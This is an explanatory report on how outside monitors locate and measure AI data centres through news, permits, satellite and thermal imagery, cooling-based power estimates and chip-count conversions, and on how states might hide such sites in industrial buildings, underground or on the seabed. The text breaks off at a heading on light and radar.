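# Which AI computing facilities outside monitors can observe through site inspection, chip tracking and cloud provider reporting

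## Sites, chips, owners and users: what there is to observe

Companies build large artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised computer chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Governments and some researchers want to know where those chips are and what they are used for, for reasons that range from export controls to a possible treaty limiting AI development. The companies mostly keep this information private. A monitor, meaning anyone who observes from outside the company, can get information from the site, the chip, or the cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power on chips it owns or operates).

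Monitors differ in what they can do. A regulator can demand documents and enter buildings under domestic law. A foreign state has satellites and intelligence services but no right of entry. An international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have whatever access a treaty gave it. A public researcher works from photographs, permits and company announcements.

### What happens in an AI data centre

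An AI data centre is a building, or several close together, full of AI chips and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Epoch AI, a research institute that catalogues the largest ones, counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The largest in its catalogue is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW) of electricity, a measure called IT power that excludes cooling and losses.

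The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers as it learns from a very large body of data. In inference, the finished model responds to users. One response takes far less computing power than a training run, but there are many users, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI computing power went to inference. At OpenAI in 2025, inference used closer to half of the computing power, and research and training used the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

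Even that second half is not all training as laws use the word. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final run, which produces the named model, follows a long series of experiments, trial models and synthetic data generation. A company can therefore use an enormous amount of computing power without any single run being especially large.

All of these workloads can share a building. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reported that the first halls of a new campus at Abilene, Texas, were handling both training and inference soon after the chips arrived. A monitor who finds a big AI data centre therefore can't conclude from that alone that it hosts a big training run.

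### Owner, operator, user

Abilene also shows that several companies can divide control of one data centre. CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development* describes Crusoe, an infrastructure company, as the designer, developer and operator of the first two buildings, with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure as financing partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An inspector would need Crusoe's cooperation to enter the buildings and Oracle's to get the chips' serial numbers, but neither company trains OpenAI's models.

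The companies in these roles can also change. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand onto the neighbouring plot. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then declined to pursue the project and Microsoft took it over, with Crusoe still as the builder. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* now lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips to be installed there and as the "likely" user.

A running site can get a new user without any visible building work. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older Memphis data centre that xAI (now part of SpaceX) had built for its own models. It holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A monitor who had correctly recorded xAI as the site's owner and user in 2025 would have needed to update the user, though not the owner, a year later.

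OpenAI and Anthropic normally rent the hardware they use and own very little of it. Google, by contrast, owns perhaps a quarter of the world's AI computing power and has its own leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. But Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's computing power. The rest goes to Google's outside cloud customers and to internal systems such as recommendation algorithms.

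*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorts the suppliers of large-scale computing power into three groups: scientific supercomputing centres, which are mostly government-funded; private clusters, which a company may use itself or rent to another; and public clouds, where many customers share the machines on demand. The distinction matters for monitoring because only private clusters and public clouds regularly have a commercial intermediary between the chip and its user. When a company runs its models on its own chips in its own building, monitors have no intermediary to ask.

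### Five questions about a facility

Most disagreements about whether AI computing power is "observable" turn out to be about different questions. There are five that a monitor might ask of any facility:

1. Does it exist?
2. How large is it?
3. Who owns the chips?
4. Who uses them?
5. What do they run?

A public researcher can answer the first four questions about the Abilene campus. An Oracle executive showed the site to the press in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 824 MW, using satellite and drone images, regulatory filings, company disclosures and a model of how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Companies have announced who owns and who uses the campus. On the fifth question, the researcher can learn only that the computing is used for training and inference, not for which model or how much of each.

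A method that answers one question may not answer the next. Satellite images are good for the first question and fairly good for the second, at least down to about 10 MW, but nearly useless for the rest. A monitor also doesn't have to answer the questions in order. Sales records, for example, can identify a chip's owner without revealing its location. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, but many of those chips have no known address. A cloud provider's bills show the customer and the number of chip-hours, but they don't cover facilities the provider doesn't own.

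Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power each company used at the end of 2025 give some idea of how much harder the fourth question is than the second. The 90% range for SpaceXAI, which then kept most of its chips in two well-known Memphis sites and used them itself, was 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind was about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI attributes the width of DeepMind's range to uncertainty over how Google divides its computing power between DeepMind, outside customers and other uses. Better photographs of Google's buildings would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

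### Why look at computing power at all

A monitor could in principle watch the training data, the algorithms or the people instead of computing power. The standard argument for watching computing power comes from Sastry and eighteen co-authors at universities, research institutes and OpenAI. It starts from the claim that computing power matters. The amount that developers put into notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and models have improved fairly predictably as it grew. If that link broke, a regulator would learn little about AI from even a perfect count of the world's chips. The argument also rests on some properties of the hardware.

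Chips are physical objects, and a leading developer needs tens of thousands of them in one place, with fast networking, heavy cooling, a building the size of several football fields and a power connection that somebody has to approve. Data and algorithms can be copied across a border in seconds, but a chip is in one place at a time and has a fixed capacity. Whoever possesses it can therefore stop others from using it, which gives a monitor somebody to approach. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it.

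Chips are also countable. Their number multiplied by their rated speed gives a usable measure of capacity, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. The paper's premise that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify combines three separate claims and is weaker than it looks. Measuring is easy for the company that holds the chips but harder for outsiders. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten specialists, including three from the big cloud companies, none would or could give the number of chips in any region. On verification, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

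The last premise is that few firms make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Chip design has since become less concentrated. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips at a single Indiana campus, and Google also designs its own chips. Manufacturing has not changed in the same way, and it is the better stage at which to count chips because rival designers use the same factories.

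The paper rates computing power "high" on all of these properties and rates data, algorithms and talent lower on each. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, though it would be hard to defend reversing the order. The argument best supports the claim that large facilities are hard to miss. It is much less help in answering the fourth and fifth questions, where the monitor depends on the owner's or cloud provider's records.

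### From chips to training runs

Analysts compare facilities with different hardware by converting their chips into H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

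The size of a training run has a different unit, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Hardware has a speed, in FLOP per second. Getting from one to the other takes a single multiplication and an assumption about time. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose a developer keeps its chips busy at 40% of that rate. Then 100,000 of them deliver

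100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and at that speed 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Smaller clusters scale in proportion.

| H100-equivalents | Training compute in about a month | Power draw, using H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 100–130 MW |
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10–13 MW |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1–1.3 MW |

The lower power figures assume about 1 MW per thousand chips, a rule of thumb from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The higher figures scale up the 10.2 kW that Sastry and colleagues give for a standard eight-chip machine.

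The size of a site limits what it can train only within a given period, since 10,000 H100-equivalents can also reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. The table's power column is also going out of date. Abilene, with newer Nvidia chips, uses about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the projections for Microsoft's site next door work out at about 0.45. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 45 MW. Any method that finds data centres by their electricity use or heat will miss more computing power each year if its detection limit in megawatts stays the same.

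### What the monitoring is for, and where the lines are

How much of this information a monitor needs depends on the purpose. Export control is the oldest of the three purposes in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and enforcing those rules depends mainly on knowing where chips ended up and who holds them, and less on knowing what they are running. Domestic reporting rules start with the developer and the training run. Monitoring an international agreement would require answers to all five questions, for undeclared facilities (those that nobody has reported to the monitor) as well as declared ones.

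The second and third purposes usually involve a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 H100s deliver at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

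Treaty proposals set thresholds that are much further apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training from 10²² FLOP upwards, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes two other proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, that would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP.

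That thousandfold difference changes what monitors have to look for. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, a developer needs about a million H100-equivalents, which is the whole of the Abilene site. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes about a thousand, which might draw as much power as a large hospital building and could be housed in vastly more places. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because better algorithms keep raising what a model can do with a given amount of training, and nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Their ban would already have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

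## Finding a data centre from outside

A public researcher or a foreign state has to find and measure data centres without entering them. Epoch AI does this for its catalogue, and its *Methodology* explains the steps in enough detail for others to repeat them. The researchers learn that a site exists, collect images and documents about it, and then calculate its IT power and how many chips that power could run.

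### News, permits and cleared land

Outside monitors usually first learn of a data centre by reading about it. Epoch AI goes through company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases, and it learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. There is no official list. Planned power plants in the United States appear in public queues that anyone can download, but planned data centres don't, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Developers also often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. Cleanview still identified more than 500 planned American data centres.

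When a news story gives only a county, Epoch AI searches free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are coarse but frequent, for large areas of freshly cleared land. In Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found such an area, zoomed in and saw that the buildings beside it matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They also came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

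The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more doubtful about this kind of search. It was written by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, and who thinks even a very large data centre may look too generic to find without knowing roughly where it is. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because in Mississippi the newspaper had already narrowed the search to one county. A monitor searching a whole country without press reports would have a much harder job.

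Once the researchers have an address, they look for permits. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the main power fails, and because diesel engines pollute, an American developer normally needs an air quality permit for them. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the total capacity is a decent guide to peak power, but the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less. Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

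Permits are the best evidence about buildings that don't exist yet, but they go out of date. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, which suggests that phase will finish later than planned. In many places, especially outside the United States, local authorities publish no permits online.

### From fans to megawatts

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory of the same size. Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, sits around the building or on the roof. A row of backup generators runs along one side. The site also has a substation, which in the United States looks from above like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China and the Gulf may be indoors. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

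Cooling does most of the work in the calculation. The electricity that goes into the servers comes out as heat, and something has to get rid of it. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about power and that cooling is a very useful clue to it. With images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better, an analyst can tell the type of unit and count the units and the fans on each. Epoch AI compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove. Then:

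IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also removes. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's electricity demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another figure.

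The weakness of this method is that a photograph doesn't show how hard the cooling equipment can work. According to Epoch AI, the real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, depending on the chosen operating point. (An earlier version of the method, quoted by 404 Media, attributed this to fan speed.) Errors in practice have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These checks make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

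The first step can work well, as it did at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those numbers the model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure calculated from the water flow given in a permit for the towers. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each finished building at only 79 MW. The permit therefore confirms the cooling capacity, but estimating the load inside the building still takes judgement.

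An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. When Epoch AI treated the units at Fairwater as cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard building is a more serious problem because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI could recognise Amazon's Mississippi buildings by their shape, but the cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter.

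Comparing several rough estimates can partly make up for the imprecision of each. For the Abilene campus, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, from sources that included company reports and the cooling model. It settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

Companies sometimes disclose which chips they have installed and how many, but researchers usually have to estimate the number from the building's power. For example, a building might have 79 MW of IT power and be full of H100s. Each H100 draws about 1.28 kW, including its share of the server, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1.45 kW. Dividing 79 MW by 1.45 kW gives roughly 54,000 chips.

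It is hard to know which chips to put into the sum. Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of what each company has been buying, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mixture of two recent generations of Google's own chips. So the estimate of computing power also depends on knowing who owns the chips and on separate evidence about sales, neither of which a monitor would have for an unknown building with an unknown owner.

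How much the choice of chip matters is clear at Omaha, where Epoch AI gives every building the same 79 MW.

| Omaha building | Starts operating | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 |

The three existing buildings together hold 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW. The exact figures in the last two rows may well change, because they are based on cleared land and on chips that Google has yet to install, but the direction is not in doubt.

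Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined satellite images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They excluded the north zone because its buildings had few or no cooling towers and so probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. In some images, a colour fringe around the fans indicated that they were turning, and one image appeared to show water vapour above a tower. Cottier and Bye concluded from such signs that three of the four buildings were running.

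Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* nevertheless gives the site 170 MW. Epoch AI excludes one building that is not yet in use and multiplies the capacity of the others by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. Satellite images can't show whether racks are in use, so that figure had to come from a document. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study, mentions two cross-checks on the 286 MW, the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and that of the backup generators (230 MW).

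From Huawei's sales, Cottier and Bye estimate that the running buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. By this estimate, Omaha has about 1.4 times Horinger's electrical power and 2.5 times its computing power, and Colossus 2 has about seven times Horinger's electrical power and 14 times its computing power. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. A monitor who ranked the three sites by electricity would get the order right but badly underestimate the gaps in computing power.

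### How much of the world's computing power this finds

When Epoch AI launched the catalogue in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their computing power at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or around 15% of the roughly 15 million that customers had received worldwide. The 15% is the share that Epoch AI had covered, as 404 Media correctly reported, but some press reports have called it the hidden share. Koopmanschap and Barten make a smaller error in their comparison of monitoring methods by applying the 15% to a later total of 20.2 million chips, although the figure was a share of computing power at an earlier date.

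Coverage has grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026. The institute estimates the catalogue's share of the world's AI computing power at 46% for 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

The rest isn't necessarily hard to find, because Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The 46% is better evidence of what outsiders can find than of what they can't. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the remainder a government with its own satellites would find.

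### Checking what companies say

For a site that a monitor already knows, images can test official claims. The Federation of American Scientists' report does this for two.

The first is a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 as a 100 MW site with 20 data halls. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the report. The company first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, which the pace of building in the images made implausible. It later gave December 2026 as the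 date for the first phase.

The company at Ajman claimed more than it had built, whereas xAI had installed more gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis than its permits covered. It had permits for 15 temporary turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Discovering the excess required both the permit and the photographs, because the count of 35 had to be compared with the permitted number.

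The same site shows how rough power estimates can be. The cooling equipment suggested a range of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. The substations gave a better estimate. The local utility had labelled one planned substation as 150 MW on a public satellite image, and a third, unlabelled one looked about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed roughly that figure.

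These two cases are good evidence that images can catch a false statement about construction or outdoor equipment, but weaker evidence about computing power, which neither case measured. According to the report, images suit construction better than operation, because little changes outside the building after the builders leave. Free images are old or coarse, and a recent sharp one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

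### How visibility fades with size

Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists concentrate on very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how easy smaller sites are to find, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide them. (Deliberate hiding can defeat these methods at larger sites too.) They describe the cooling equipment at sites of three sizes and compare it with that of ordinary buildings.

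| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

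A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is noticeable from outside because it has unusual cooling for a building its size. The computing equipment fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents lacks this sign, because cooling towers only make economic sense above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 100 looks like any building with air conditioning.

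The experimental support comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

The 10 MW figure that people now treat as the limit of satellite detection comes from this one small open study. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, or the program might find some smaller sites and miss others. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure is still a reasonable guess, because the economics of cooling towers also suggest a change somewhere near 10 MW. Detection isn't guaranteed above that size either,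 since some Amazon buildings have no visible fans.

Recognising a data centre is also easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads in a country with a million commercial buildings, and somebody would have to check them all.

Newer chips also provide more computing power within the same limit. At the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building in 2028, 10 MW would run about 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

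### Heat and electricity records

Thermal images record heat rather than reflected sunlight, and could help to show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to determine when a site has started operating and to identify its equipment. Drones need access to the airspace, which a foreign government can refuse. Satellites don't need that access, and the commercial operator SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough for useful detail on buildings and their equipment, but presents it as a subject for future research. A thermal image wouldn't identify the source of the heat, so a warm building could be a factory rather than a data centre.

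Electricity records can point to a site that nobody has thought to photograph. A data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A monitor could search a utility's records for that pattern, but only with the utility's cooperation, which a foreign state is unlikely to get. Public researchers must rely on what utilities and grid operators choose to announce.

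Even full access would leave many candidates. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, most likely an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power at a steady rate, as do some factories and cold stores. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. The list of candidates at 10 MW is short enough to check by hand, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 0.1 MW data centre is one of millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers.

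On-site generation makes these records even less useful. In May 2025 the Memphis utility reported that it was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 MW, a figure that excluded any power from the site's gas turbines. For Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A company that generated all its own power wouldn't appear in the utility's records as a large customer. But turbines are big, have visible exhaust stacks and need air quality permits in the United States, so monitors can usually still find the company through its turbines or their permits. Epoch AI also expects nearly every large site to connect to the grid eventually, even if it starts on its own power.

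### Who is inside, and doing what

Outside monitors can estimate a site's capacity perfectly and still not know who uses it, because the rental arrangement for a particular building is often secret. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative".

Outside monitors can never see the exact workload. A spinning fan or a plume of vapour shows that chips are producing heat, but the heat from a training run looks the same from above as the heat from answering customers. Knowing the type of hardware does not identify the workload either. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, the two activities a monitor would most want to tell apart.

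## Data centres that are disguised, underground or under water

Nearly all the evidence on finding data centres from outside comes from facilities that nobody was hiding. Some of these are obscure because they are small, belong to an unfamiliar company or are in a country with few public records. The owner of a hidden facility, most likely a state, is actively trying to stop monitors from learning that it exists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the extreme case as a secret national project with excellent security, which the monitor may not even suspect.

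### Why results from obscure sites don't carry over

A test on obscure sites measures how often ordinary building practices reveal a data centre. Commercial developers put cooling equipment where it is cheapest, apply for permits and announce projects to investors. The small study behind the 10 MW limit for satellites tested its program on such sites. A state that knows what monitors look for can change some of these practices. It can also keep permits secret, close its airspace to drones and tell the electricity company not to disclose the site.

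Deliberate concealment matters more because monitors rely on combining methods. If three methods each miss 30% of obscure sites for unrelated reasons, together they would miss less than 3%. But if one government has worked against all three, the reasons are no longer unrelated, and the combined figure could be 30% or more.

The results do apply to hidden sites when a method fails, since one that misses sites nobody is hiding will probably miss hidden ones of the same size. The effort of hiding a site can also help the monitor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a state building underground, or disguising a data centre as another kind of facility, would have to spend more and involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

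### Inside an ordinary industrial building

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think a disguised data centre is the easiest of the three to build unnoticed. Equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, staff come and go as they would at any workplace, and there is little construction to photograph. Customs and suppliers' records are better evidence while it is being built. A domestic regulator or an exporting country's government can get these records, but a public researcher mostly can't.

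A data centre has to get rid of the heat from its running chips, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for concealed data centres. A disguise doesn't reduce the heat, but the monitor still has to distinguish it from a factory's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling never stop. Some factories also run continuously, so a foreign state could use this sign to narrow a list of suspected sites but not to confirm that a particular site is a data centre.

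Repairs at a hidden data centre are almost invisible to satellites because technicians and spare parts go in through the door. Monitors are more likely to learn of repairs from the technicians and the firms that supply the parts.

An owner could also hide undeclared chips inside a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips kept in a secret room or in plain sight among the declared ones. Satellites can't detect either, and only an inspector inside the building could find them.

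### Underground

An underground site is easiest to detect during excavation. Intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart note that these may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel or cavern. Building underground also isn't proof that an owner is evading a treaty, since the owner might want protection from attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

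Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from a running data centre's fans and compressors, even when these are hidden from cameras. The sensors have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. An inspectorate with treaty rights could install them openly, while a foreign state would have to do so covertly.

A large power line would be another clue, but a site without one could still hold a data centre. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some American aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and conclude that a state could probably generate substantial power in secret. Maintenance is much easier than at sea, because technicians can walk in, but satellites or local informants might notice the regular flow of people and parts through the entrances.

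### On the seabed

An underwater data centre consists of sealed containers, or pods, with a cable to the shore for power and data. Seawater carries the heat away. The best-known example is Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran a pod of 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The pod used 240 kilowatts and had no GPUs. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. Highlander, in China, is the only company now running such data centres commercially.

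Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could carry out a training run under water on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that H100s with their servers and network switches would draw about 150 MW, and use 200 MW as a high figure in case the hardware is denser. At 2 MW per pod, which is more than anyone has verifiably put on the seabed, the site would need 75 to 100 pods on 1.7 to 9 hectares. These figures are probably too high for newer chips. At the Abilene campus's 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, the same computing capacity would draw 80 MW and need about 40 pods.

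Supplying power to an underwater data centre would be routine, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and cooling would be easier than on land. Networking would be harder. Copper links between racks work up to about 3 metres and the usual optical ones up to about 50, so the equipment has to sit close together. Technicians also have to maintain it constantly by reseating optical connectors, cleaning fibres and replacing failed parts.

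Meta's training run for the largest version of Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Natick's low failure rate gives little reason to expect fewer, because the dry nitrogen that protected its servers from corrosion does not help with faulty optical links.

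Not every interruption requires a repair, so the figure of 419 overstates how often somebody would need to open a pod. But in current designs, any repair requires bringing the whole pod to the surface first. Subsea Cloud, an American company, says it can do that in 4 to 16 hours, but has not demonstrated it at scale. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could make up for the missing technicians with many spare links and chips, but would still lose a lot of time and money.

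#### Heat

The study estimates how much the site would warm the water above it:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A 150 MW data centre in a calm lake would warm the water by an estimated 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by around 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a satellite might detect the lake site. On most open coasts, the current would dilute the heat until the warming was too small to distinguish from natural variation.

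Satellites have followed a warm plume for 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface, so its plume is easier to detect than an underwater data centre's would be. SatVu's new thermal satellite takes sharp images, but it doesn't solve this problem because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that other satellites use to correct sea temperatures for water vapour in the air.

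#### Sound

Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, at 100 or 120 hertz. The study estimates the noise of the whole site at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, compared with about 156 for one offshore wind turbine. The US Navy's long-range listening network relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, but existing pods lie in shallow water, at about 35 metres. A floating listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km of the site to detect it, which would probably put the device inside the country's 22 km territorial sea.

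An underwater microphone would pick up only a hum, which ships, wind farms and pumping stations also produce. To identify the source, a monitor would need something like a small underwater vehicle with sonar, which could cover the whole site in a few passes. A foreign state that tried this without permission would risk discovery, but an inspectorate could investigate openly if the treaty allowed seabed surveys or fixed microphones. A government that refused such a clause would attract suspicion.

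#### Light and radar

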